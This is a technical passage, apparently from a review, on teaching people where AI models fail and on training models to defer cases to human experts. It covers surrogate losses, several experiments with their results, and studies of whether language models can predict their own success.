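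The researchers also tested the summaries on sets of photographs that had one object in common. The language model summarised pictures of apples as "fruit" when it saw only captions from inside the set. With captions from outside the set and five rounds of counterexamples, it came up with "apple". On average, though, the outside captions improved the scores only slightly, and the extra rounds made little measurable difference. The scores are a rough guide to quality. For the night highway images, for example, a rival method's "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions" scored higher than IntegrAI's summary, although it didn't mention the absence of cars.

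### Lessons on traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people recruited online. Some looked for traffic lights in the blurred road images with the detector's help. Others answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

Everyone who worked with an AI first saw a card showing its overall accuracy, people's overall accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on certain kinds of case. People who received onboarding then took one lesson per region, ten for the road images and seven for the exam questions. In each lesson, they tried one case from the region and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, and the accuracy of both the AI and people in that region. They could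 also look through more cases from the region. In some conditions, the screen showed the advice again during the test whenever a case fell within a region.

For the road images, each of the four groups had 50 people, and each person judged 20 images per condition. One group practised on cases from Domino's regions and got feedback but no descriptions.

| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: chose "Use AI Answer" | Exam questions: accuracy |
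|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% |
| With onboarding and displayed advice | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| With displayed advice only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% |
| With practice on Domino's regions | 80.4% | 24.4% | – |

On the traffic light task, people who had onboarding scored 5.4 points higher than people who had the AI without it (p = 0.042 after adjusting for the number of comparisons). They also outscored both the AI alone (by 3.6 points) and people alone (by 4.1), as complementarity requires, but the researchers didn't test those two differences for statistical significance. Going by the published standard errors, the lead over the AI is probably real, while the lead over people alone falls just short of significance.

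It is less certain that the regions and their descriptions produced the gain. The group that practised on Domino's regions did not do significantly better than the group without onboarding, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the improvement. But the Domino group scored 2.2 points below the people who had the full lessons, well within the margin of error. People who had no lessons and only saw advice during the test came within 1.2 points of the full-lesson group.

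The descriptions are another reason for doubt. One of the ten was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Most of the others were nearly as general, so people can't have learned much from them about where the detector fails. They may just have learned that the detector was worth using more often. They pressed the button for 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% without onboarding. The instructions told people not to press it if they had reached the same answer themselves, so these figures don't include all agreement with the AI. Practice with feedback may also have made people better at reading blurred images, but nobody tested them without the AI afterwards.

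The region descriptions were clearer for the exam questions, but the results were worse. One region covered US politics, government and history, and another covered calculations. IntegrAI could use the subject names, which probably helped. But onboarding made no difference to accuracy. Displaying the advice without lessons seemed to make people less accurate, though the drop from 75.0% to 69.8% could be chance (adjusted p = 0.10). Displaying it this way also added about six seconds per question.

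Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons didn't help. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, so there were fewer questions on which people could do better than it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, which warned even people who hadn't had the lessons.

### Were there weak areas to teach?

Stringham and colleagues considered other explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo might have had no weak areas worth teaching, IntegrAI might have failed to find the ones it had, or people might have learned where the AI fails without the team becoming more accurate.

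To decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching, they use two measures:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Here are both measures for the road images, with an invented group of 40 night images that show wet roads.

| Group | Model wrong | Model right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
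| All images | 190 | 810 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Night | 160 | 240 | 84% | 0.67 |
| Night with wet roads | 30 | 10 | 16% | 3.00 |
| Day | 30 | 570 | 16% | 0.05 |

A warning about all images would cover every error but would be useless, because the model is usually right. A warning about wet roads at night would be correct three times out of four but would cover few of the errors. A warning about all night images is a reasonable compromise. Stringham's team treated an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough to teach, and noted that a hospital might want a lower threshold.

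By this standard, GPT-3.5-turbo did have weak areas. They included all five MMLU maths subjects and two health subjects, which covered 37% of its errors on health questions. The researchers also tested the models on MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by skill. GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak skills, covering 38% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, covering 11%, so a person taught about that skill would still be unprepared for nearly 90% of GPT-4o's mistakes on these problems.

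Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods could recover these areas without seeing the labels that defined them. The simplest, which they call Direct, gives GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asks what they have in common. D5 also gives GPT-4o the questions the model got right, for contrast. IntegrAI and a method based on Mapper graphs group questions by their embeddings before a language model describes each group. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched the known areas, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Each known area got the score of its best-matching description.

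| Method | School maths, GPT-4o | School maths, GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU maths, GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| D5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| IntegrAI | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Mapper graphs | – | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often omitted something important. For example, the Direct method's description of abstract algebra mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, and scored 4. IntegrAI's was about complex problem-solving and logical reasoning, and scored 3. The number of areas to find didn't seem to matter, since the methods did no better on GPT-4o's single weak skill than on GPT-3.5-turbo's five.

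A method scores higher for finding known areas but loses nothing for describing weaknesses that don't exist, so the scores can't show which method would produce the most reliable lesson. Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions could explain why teaching failed on MMLU. That is plausible in general, but the descriptions people saw in that experiment were mostly clear.

### Teaching people to predict errors

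Stringham and colleagues then ran their own experiment with the MMLU questions and descriptions from 2023, but changed the outcome measure. Their 20 participants said whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain, without having to answer the question themselves. After that, they studied the descriptions, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants did better the second time. The average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations) and statistically significant (p = 0.0009).

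The results varied greatly by subject. The table gives the share of correct judgements for some of them.

| Questions | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| School statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions outside the taught areas | 0.00 | 0.63 |

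Nearly all the subjects on which people improved were named in the descriptions. The subjects on which they got worse were not, and people seem to have matched these to the wrong description. They had learned that the AI does well on sociology and apparently counted moral scenarios as sociology. They expected the AI to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and 3 times afterwards. They also seem to have matched statistics and machine learning to maths, which they had learned the AI does badly on.

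A description in words therefore leaves it unclear where a region ends. Showing people a contrasting case from the edge of each region, as in the example-based lessons, might have helped.

The last row of the table also makes the average improvement less impressive. It covers questions that none of the descriptions fit, where the correct response was to recognise that none applied. Nobody could do that before seeing the descriptions, so the starting score of zero doesn't measure what people knew. If these questions made up 5 of the 20, as seems likely, they alone would have raised the average score by about 0.16. The average gain was 0.11 for people with a graduate-level background in computer science and 0.20 for the others, so the rises and falls on the remaining 15 questions may have roughly cancelled out.

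The study also had no control group that judged the questions twice without lessons in between. Judging the test questions a second time, without feedback, could hardly explain the jump from 0.13 to 0.87 on global facts, but it might explain some of the smaller changes. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Other users might learn less from the same lessons, although participants without a computer science background gained more than those with one.

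### When predicting errors helps the team

Whether better predictions make the team more accurate depends on how well the person does without the AI. Suppose someone has always used the AI for a group of questions and now answers them alone. The error rate on the group changes from m, the AI's, to h, the person's. If the group's error ratio is R, then m = R/(1 + R), so the change helps only if

h < R/(1 + R).

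In a group of questions that only just meets the error-ratio threshold of 0.5, the AI is wrong on a third of the questions. In the 2023 experiment, people who answered the MMLU questions alone were wrong on 47%. If they did no better on this group, following the warning would raise their error rate from 33% to 47%. The warning would help them only if the error ratio were above about 0.9. Neither coverage nor the error ratio accounts for how accurate people are on their own, so a weak area can look worth teaching even when people should still rely on the AI there.

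This also complicates the new measure, because Stringham and colleagues wanted to know whether people could predict when the AI would fail, but asked whether they would use it. Someone who gives the AI a 40% chance of being right and themselves a 25% chance should use it, even though they expect it to fail. Asking people how likely the AI is to be right would separate the two judgements.

Team accuracy can also rise when people have learned little about where the AI fails, as may have happened with the traffic lights. If researchers measure only team accuracy, they can't tell whether people got better at deciding when to rely on the AI or better at the task itself. Measuring only how well people predict the AI's failures wouldn't show whether that knowledge was useful. To find out why a lesson failed, researchers would need both measures, along with people's unaided accuracy on the same kinds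 of case. The usefulness of a correct prediction also depends on what people can use instead of the AI. Someone who knows that a model is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator if they have one, even if they are bad at arithmetic themselves.

The same problem arises when no people are involved. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had one language model monitor another and intervene when it predicted failure. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the monitor could tell them apart 94% of the time. Yet its interventions lowered one model's performance by 26 percentage points and had almost no effect on another's, because they fixed some runs that would have failed but disrupted others that would have succeeded. On a benchmark where failures were common, they improved performance by 2.8 points. The researchers recommend a 50-task pilot to check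 whether intervening helps before relying on it.

### Weak areas in newer models

Both experiments on MMLU used answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind today's models. Newer methods for finding weak areas have been applied to stronger models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the questions in a test into a tree of skills, from broad to narrow, and identifies skills on which a model does significantly worse than a chosen standard. If a model is bad at algebra only because it is bad at abstract algebra, the method reports abstract algebra. On one maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini was right on 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. The researchers used such findings to choose new training data for models, not to warn users.

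Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, also build a tree, but they use the models' results to choose its branches. A language model proposes ways to divide the questions without seeing how any model did on them. The program keeps the division that makes each model's results most consistent within a group and the differences between models largest, while avoiding very small groups. They tested it on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking of weak areas from one half of the questions mostly held for the other half, with correlations between 0.70 and 1.00.

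These areas were weaker on some tests than on others. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 was right on 73% of questions overall but only about 41% in its weak areas, an error ratio of about 1.5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 86% overall and nearly 85% in its weak areas. That is an error ratio of 0.18, well below the threshold Stringham's team used.

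Some of the striking contrasts may also be based on very few questions. On anatomy questions in MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.0%. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 17 right answers out of 21, so the whole gap could be four questions. The researchers had also picked out this gap as the largest of many. Weak areas can also change between versions of a model. GPT-5.4 was 41 points worse than GPT-5.2 at calculations with large numbers, though their overall scores on that test were less than a point apart.

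A fixed set of questions can reveal only the weaknesses it tests. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that keeps probing a model for recurring failures, and it found a much broader range than standard benchmarks had. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts failures by cause instead of topic, using results from 83 models on 35 datasets. Causes may be harder to teach than topics, because a user has to recognise a risky question before seeing the answer, and knowing that a model is bad at trigonometry helps with that more than knowing that it misreads questions.

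Chen and colleagues compared models but did not test whether people could learn the identified areas, or how well people do on the same questions.

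## Learning to defer: training a model to hand cases to a person

If a machine applies the allocation rule, it has to learn where the person makes mistakes, using a record of the person's past answers and the correct ones. People then don't have to learn where the model fails.

### From declining a case to handing it over

The idea goes back to pattern-recognition systems that could decline to answer. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied the balance between how often such a system errs and how often it declines. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining always carries a penalty of c, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that chance must be at least 80%.

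Someone usually has to decide the declined cases, and that person will be better at some than at others. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed penalty for declining with the person's actual loss on each case, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's loss never varies, as when the person is always right.

Their method gives each case a probability π of going to the person, and training minimises

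(1 − π)·(model's loss) + π·(person's loss).

Mozannar and Sontag found that this could fail badly on photographs. The model kept fitting its training images until its loss on them was almost zero, while the person's loss stayed the same. The total loss was therefore lowest with π at zero, so the system learned never to defer.

### Deferral as an extra class

Suppose that a model could learn the true probability of every class k for a case x, written P(k | x). If it answers, it should choose the likeliest class, and it will be right with that probability. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best rule is then

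q(x) = 0 (defer) if P(person right | x) ≥ the largest P(k | x), and q(x) = 1 otherwise.

This is the earlier comparison of m(x) with h(x), applied to the best possible model. The person can still be more likely to be right than that model, because they can have side information, meaning knowledge that the model can't see. P(person right | x) is an average over all the side information the person might have.

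Training can't directly minimise the number of team errors, for the same reason that IntegrAI had to give its regions gradual edges. A small adjustment to the network usually changes neither the model's answers nor who gets which case, so the error count doesn't show which adjustments would reduce errors. The model's answers and the assignment of cases also interact, because a better answer from the model helps only if the model handles that case.

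Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss treats "defer" as one more class. A network for K classes has K + 1 outputs, which a function called softmax turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. Let p₁ to p_K be the outputs for the classes and p_D the output for deferral. If y is the correct class, the loss on a training case is

−log p_y − 1(person right)·log p_D.

The first term falls as the output for the correct class rises. The second term applies only if the person got the case right, and it falls as the deferral output, p_D, rises. After training, the system defers whenever p_D is at least as large as every class output.

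To find where this loss is lowest, take all the cases that look the same to the model, and let a be the share of them that the person gets right. The average loss on these cases is

−Σ P(k | x)·log p_k − a·log p_D.

Each output has a weight w, the number that multiplies its logarithm. Because the outputs add up to 1, one can rise only if another falls. Moving a tiny amount from output i to output j changes the loss by that amount times wᵢ/pᵢ − wⱼ/pⱼ. At the minimum no such move helps, so w/p must be the same for every output, which makes the outputs proportional to their weights. The class weights add up to 1 and the deferral weight is a, so

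p_k = P(k | x)/(1 + a) and p_D = a/(1 + a).

Dividing everything by 1 + a doesn't change which number is largest, so the system defers exactly when the ideal rule does.

For example, suppose there are two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the person is right 70% of the time. Dividing 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 by their sum, 1.7, gives outputs of 0.353, 0.235 and 0.412. The output for deferral is the largest, so the person gets the case, and the chance of an error falls from 40% to 30%. If the person were right only 50% of the time, the outputs would be 0.400, 0.267 and 0.333, and the model would answer.

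This surrogate loss was the first consistent one for deferral with more than two classes, meaning that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the error count. But that is guaranteed only for a network that can represent any function and has unlimited data, and real networks meet neither condition.

### Recovering the person's accuracy

The deferral output also contains an estimate of how often the person is right. Since p_D = a/(1 + a), we have a = p_D/(1 − p_D). In the example, 0.412/0.588 gives back 0.70.

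Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this estimate can exceed 100%. At the true minimum, p_D is at most one half because a is at most 1, but a softmax does not enforce that limit. A deferral output of 0.6, for example, would mean that the person is right 150% of the time.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The deferral output should therefore never have exceeded 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, but it was above 0.5 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images.

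The system can still make the right decisions, because its decisions depend only on which output is largest. Verma and Nalisnick consider a person who is always right and a model that can only guess between two classes. The correct outputs are 0.25 for each class and 0.5 for deferral, but a network that gives deferral an output near 1 would send the same cases to the person. The error matters when someone needs the output's actual value, for instance to tell a hospital how often its doctors will be wrong on the cases they receive.

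They solve this by replacing the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no outputs. Each class output estimates the probability of its class, and the deferral output directly estimates the probability that the person is right. In the example, the outputs would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. This loss is also consistent, though the class outputs no longer have to add up to 1.

On the CIFAR-10 test, the new estimates of the expert's accuracy were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for the softmax version, even after the researchers capped its estimates at 100%. The new system was also about as accurate as the old one, or more accurate, at detecting hate speech, classifying galaxies and diagnosing skin lesions.

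### Training the classifier and the rule together

A simpler way to defer, which Raghu and colleagues used for eye photographs, is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two models' confidence on each case. Training the models together is worthwhile only if it does better than this.

When a model's capacity is limited, training it to defer can make it more accurate on the cases it keeps by letting it get worse on the cases it hands over. Suppose the traffic-light detector from the first section could be retrained to get 98% of day images right instead of 95%, but its accuracy on night images would fall from 60% to 40%. Training that ignored the person would not lead to this change, because the detector's overall accuracy would drop from 81% to about 75%. But if the person takes the night images, the team gets 588 + 340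 = 928 of the 1,000 images right, up from 910.

Mozannar and Sontag describe a problem with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate two classes with a straight line. A line can separate the classes in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where the person is always right. A line fitted to all the cases will probably separate the classes poorly in both groups. If the person takes the larger group, the line has to fit only the smaller one, and the person and the classifier together can do as well as possible.

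They tested this on 200 simulated problems of this kind. Training the classifier and rule together beat comparing confidences by 6.4 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1), and about matched a system given each case's group. But the gain came from a modified loss that does not reward the classifier for answering cases the person gets right. The consistent loss did no better than comparing confidences, because it still fitted the classifier to cases it would hand over.

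Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, combined the two approaches. They trained the model with a loss like the one Madras and colleagues introduced, but decided who should answer by comparing estimates of the model's and the person's confidence.

A flexible enough model can improve by day without getting worse at night, so there is no trade-off to exploit. The best such classifier predicts the most likely class for every case. Designers can therefore train it alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and arrive at the same ideal rule.

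*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) puts bounds on the difference for yes-or-no questions. It measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a kind of model can divide up in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines on a flat plane. If designers choose the best kind of classifier with dimension d and the best kind of rule with dimension r, the most that separate training can lose on any problem is between 1/(d + 1) and r/d. That is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point when d is 1,000 and r is 10, but at least 25 points when d is 3. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier grew.

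The amount of data matters too. With only 2,000 training images and an expert simulated to be perfect on five of the ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 70.1% of the time, while comparing confidences was right 62.3% of the time. They attribute this to training one network instead of two. But separate training may do better when the person has answered only a small share of the training cases, because the classifier can learn from all the cases, while joint training uses only the answered ones. Charusaie and colleagues found this in their simulations. Joint training improved when the classifier was first trained on all the cases, but it still did worse than separate training when the person had answered few of them.

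### A hard problem and a new loss

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, showed that joint training can be extremely hard even for very simple models. They considered yes-or-no questions for which the classifier and the allocation rule are both straight lines, or flat boundaries if there are more than two features. Without deferral, if some line makes no errors, a standard method finds one quickly. With deferral, even if some pair of lines makes no errors, no fast method is certain to find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, the rate for guessing. (The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe.)

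The proof uses a person who always answers no. The team then answers yes only when the rule gives the case to the model and the model answers yes, so the case must be on the correct side of both lines. Researchers already knew that learning a region defined by two lines is hard. The result applies to the worst case, so many practical problems may be easier.

The researchers offered two ways to cope. One is an exact search for the best pair of lines, which is practical for moderately sized problems. The other is a new surrogate loss:

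−2·log(p_y + 1(person right)·p_D).

The new loss differs from the 2020 loss on cases the person gets right. For those cases, the 2020 loss adds −log p_y and −log p_D. These terms can't both be small, because p_y and p_D sum to at most 1, so the loss is never below 1.39, its value when each is one half. The new loss is zero whenever p_y and p_D sum to 1. The classifier can therefore neglect those cases without increasing the loss and use its capacity on others.

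On one simulated problem with 1,000 training cases, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The exact search reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method 21.4%.

Mozannar and colleagues proved that minimising the new loss finds a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, if the chosen kind of model, such as a straight line, allows such a pair. They left open whether the loss is also consistent, and the two-class example shows that it isn't. If the person is right 70% of the time whichever class is correct, the new loss is lowest with outputs of 0.391 and 0.222 for the two classes and 0.387 for deferring. The model then answers with a 40% chance of error, when the person's would have been 30%. The top two outputs are very close, and in their experiments the researchers tuned the threshold for deferring on separate data, which could correct a mistake like this.

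### Learning where a person errs from few answers

All these methods need the person's answers, which are expensive to collect. A hospital that adopts an X-ray system may have millions of images with known diagnoses, but very few that a particular radiologist on its staff has read. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training a model on the cases the person has answered to predict when that person will be wrong, then using its predictions for the rest.

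Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm also chooses which cases to ask about. It starts with a set of possible rules for where the person errs, finds cases on which the remaining rules disagree, asks the person to answer some of them, and discards every rule that the answers contradict. Once the remaining rules are similar enough, it uses one to predict the person's errors on a large set of cases, and trains the classifier and allocation rule on those predictions. This reverses onboarding, because the machine learns where the person errs. Choosing the cases reduces the number of answers needed, much as it does for a learner who can choose which road images to ask about.

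According to their bounds, reducing the team's excess error from 10% to 1% takes about 200 times as many answers if the cases are random, but only a little over twice as many if the algorithm chooses them. Part of that difference comes from a stronger assumption. The algorithm works only if the person's errors exactly follow a fixed rule in the initial set. A radiologist who misses a tumour through tiredness would break this assumption, and one such slip could make the algorithm permanently discard the correct rule. The researchers tested the algorithm only on simulated data in which the person was always right on one side of a point and always wrong on the other.

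Madras and colleagues suggest that the answers can come from several people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling answers makes data easier to get, but a system trained on pooled answers learns about an average person and may miss what a particular radiologist is good at.

### Tests with real people's answers

Many early tests used simulated people. Madras and colleagues invented three decision-makers, one highly accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent, because records of real decisions were hard to obtain. Simulated experts often have clear strengths, such as being perfect on five classes and guessing on the rest, which makes them easy for a model to learn about.

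*Who Should Predict?* compared the main methods on both simulated and human answers. The table gives the team's accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a rule much like Chow's, which defers whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold, without predicting which cases the person will get right.

| Task | Person | New loss | 2020 loss | Yes-or-no outputs | Comparing confidences | Confidence threshold |
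|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, error-free pair exists | Simulated | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Simulated | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Real | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Heavily distorted photographs | Real | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Hate speech | Real | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Predicting reoffending | Real | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
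| Collapsed lungs on X-rays | Real | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Cloudy areas on lung X-rays | Real | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
| Average of all nine sets with real people | Real | 86.5 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.6 |

(The average includes three sets of less distorted photographs.)

The new loss clearly beat comparing confidences when the people were simulated, but only slightly when they were real. On data from real people, it did no better on average than a simple confidence threshold. Most of the differences on that data are under two points, and some are probably due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that teams often did better than the person or the model alone, and they recommend trying a comparison of confidences first.

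The human data may explain why the more complicated methods gained so little. For the hate speech and the X-rays, the "person" on each case was a randomly chosen annotator, so the methods had no individual's strengths to learn. If an average annotator is about equally good at every case, or struggles with the same cases as the model, a confidence threshold already uses most of the information that helps decide which cases to defer. The methods might gain more with a single radiologist who has an unusual speciality, but these tests don't show whether they would.

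The best-known medical test also used a simple rule. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoDoC, which leaves an existing diagnostic AI unchanged and does not use the images. It learns from past cases when to accept the AI's answer and when to rely on clinicians, based on the AI's confidence score.

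Researchers tested CoDoC on past breast-screening records from the UK, where two clinicians normally read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with that arrangement, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% without missing more cases, but only with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. The clinicians had read the scans as part of their ordinary work, so the results assume that they would be just as accurate if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

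Dividing work between a model and a person can also be less fair than leaving it all to either one. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. It rose to 44.9 when the two divided the work by comparing confidences. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together did not significantly reduce the gap. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for such gaps to the training loss, so that the system balances the whole team's fairness against its accuracy.

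### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the ideal rule compares the probability that the model's most likely class is correct with the probability that the best expert for that case is right. The 2020 loss extends naturally to this setting, with one deferral output per expert, but it works less well as experts are added. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*.

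When the training loss is at its minimum, every output is divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. In the example with class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, ten experts who are each right 70% of the time would give class outputs of 0.075 and 0.05, and an output of 0.0875 for each expert. The experts' outputs are still the largest, but they exceed the best class's output by only 0.0125, compared with 0.059 when there is one expert, so a small error in training could reverse the decision.

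Adding experts also distorts how much weight each case gets in training. A training case counts once for its correct class and once more for every expert who got it right. If six of eight experts were right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Training therefore concentrates on cases that nearly everyone finds easy, although the difficult deferral decisions involve other cases.

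One earlier fix credits only the correct expert who already has the highest output. But training pushes down the outputs of the other correct experts, so an expert who starts with a slightly lower output may never catch up. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the network trained this way never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right.

Montreuil and colleagues use a softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, so that adding an expert doesn't affect the others. In the specialist simulation, their network chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated each other, the team was right on 91.9% of images, compared with 90.8% for the classifier alone. The older methods did worse than the classifier alone. Their method also had the highest team accuracy of the methods compared when the experts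 were 5, 10 or 20 real annotators.

Deferring did not always help, though. On a task of classifying forest types, where the experts were five other models, their system scored 93.4%, while its classifier alone would have scored 94.1%.

An expert's accuracy may also depend on what information they receive. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose both an expert and an additional source of information, such as retrieved documents, before it knows what the source contains. For each pair, the system adds the expected loss to the fees for the expert and the source, then picks the pair with the lowest total. An expert who would otherwise be second best can become the best choice if a source helps them enough to outweigh its fee. Training the system requires every expert's answers both without extra information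 and with the additional sources. Collecting these answers is easy when the experts are models but would take people a great deal of time.

### When reviewers are busy

Okati and colleagues' threshold limits the share of cases that a deferral rule sends to people, so that they don't get more work than they can do. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves and colleagues, 2024) gives each expert their own limit and assigns cases using estimates of each expert's errors.

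Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider what happens when cases arrive one by one and wait in a queue. A language model answers each question several times, and the number of matching answers serves as its confidence. The system then either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to human reviewers. It defers if

The model should hand a case to a person when the cost of a wrong answer, multiplied by the chance that the model is wrong, is greater than the cost of a review plus the cost of making later questions wait longer.

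Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and a review carries a penalty of 2. With no queue, the system should defer whenever the model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the queue is long enough that another question adds a waiting penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 50%, so the model should answer some questions that the system would defer if there were no queue.

The system must also learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence, but it can check an answer only if it defers the question and a person reviews it. A system that relies on simple averages can therefore keep overestimating the model's accuracy. If the model is right 60% of the time at some level but gets the first three reviewed questions right, the average is 100%. The system may then accept every later answer at that level and never get the reviews that would correct its estimate.

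Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. The system therefore defers more at first, when there are few reviews, though it still defers less when the queue is long. They proved that the extra loss from having to learn grows, at worst, roughly with the square root of the number of questions. With a hundred times as many questions, the extra loss would be about ten times as large, so the extra loss per question falls.

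They tested the system on mathematics and medical questions with Qwen language models. Taking the queue into account greatly reduced costs, but only when reviewers couldn't keep up. The simulated reviewers were always right, so the system had to learn only about the model, and its decision rule was again Chow's, with a cost of deferring that changes with the queue.

### Whether language models know when to defer

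Agreement among a model's answers can be measured only after the model has tried the question several times. On a long task, it would be better to know beforehand whether the model will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict this.

In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most gave higher estimates, on average, to tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't, so the estimates were somewhat useful. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one to the next.

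A model that overestimates its chance of success is easier to correct than one that gives the same estimate to tasks it can solve and tasks it can't. If a model succeeds on 60% of the tasks for which it estimates 90%, a designer with records of past tasks can lower those estimates to 60%. Adjusting the other model's estimates doesn't help, because both kinds of task would still get the same estimate.

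The second experiment tested whether models could learn from their mistakes. Each model was offered nine tasks, one at a time. It earned $1 if it accepted a task and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. It could see how its earlier attempts had gone. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. On average, a model that accepted every task would break even, while one that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

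GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had mostly become more cautious, and was no better at telling which tasks it could solve. Both models chose roughly sensibly given their own estimates, but lost money because those estimates were too high. A model with this fault would keep too many cases if it decided when to defer.

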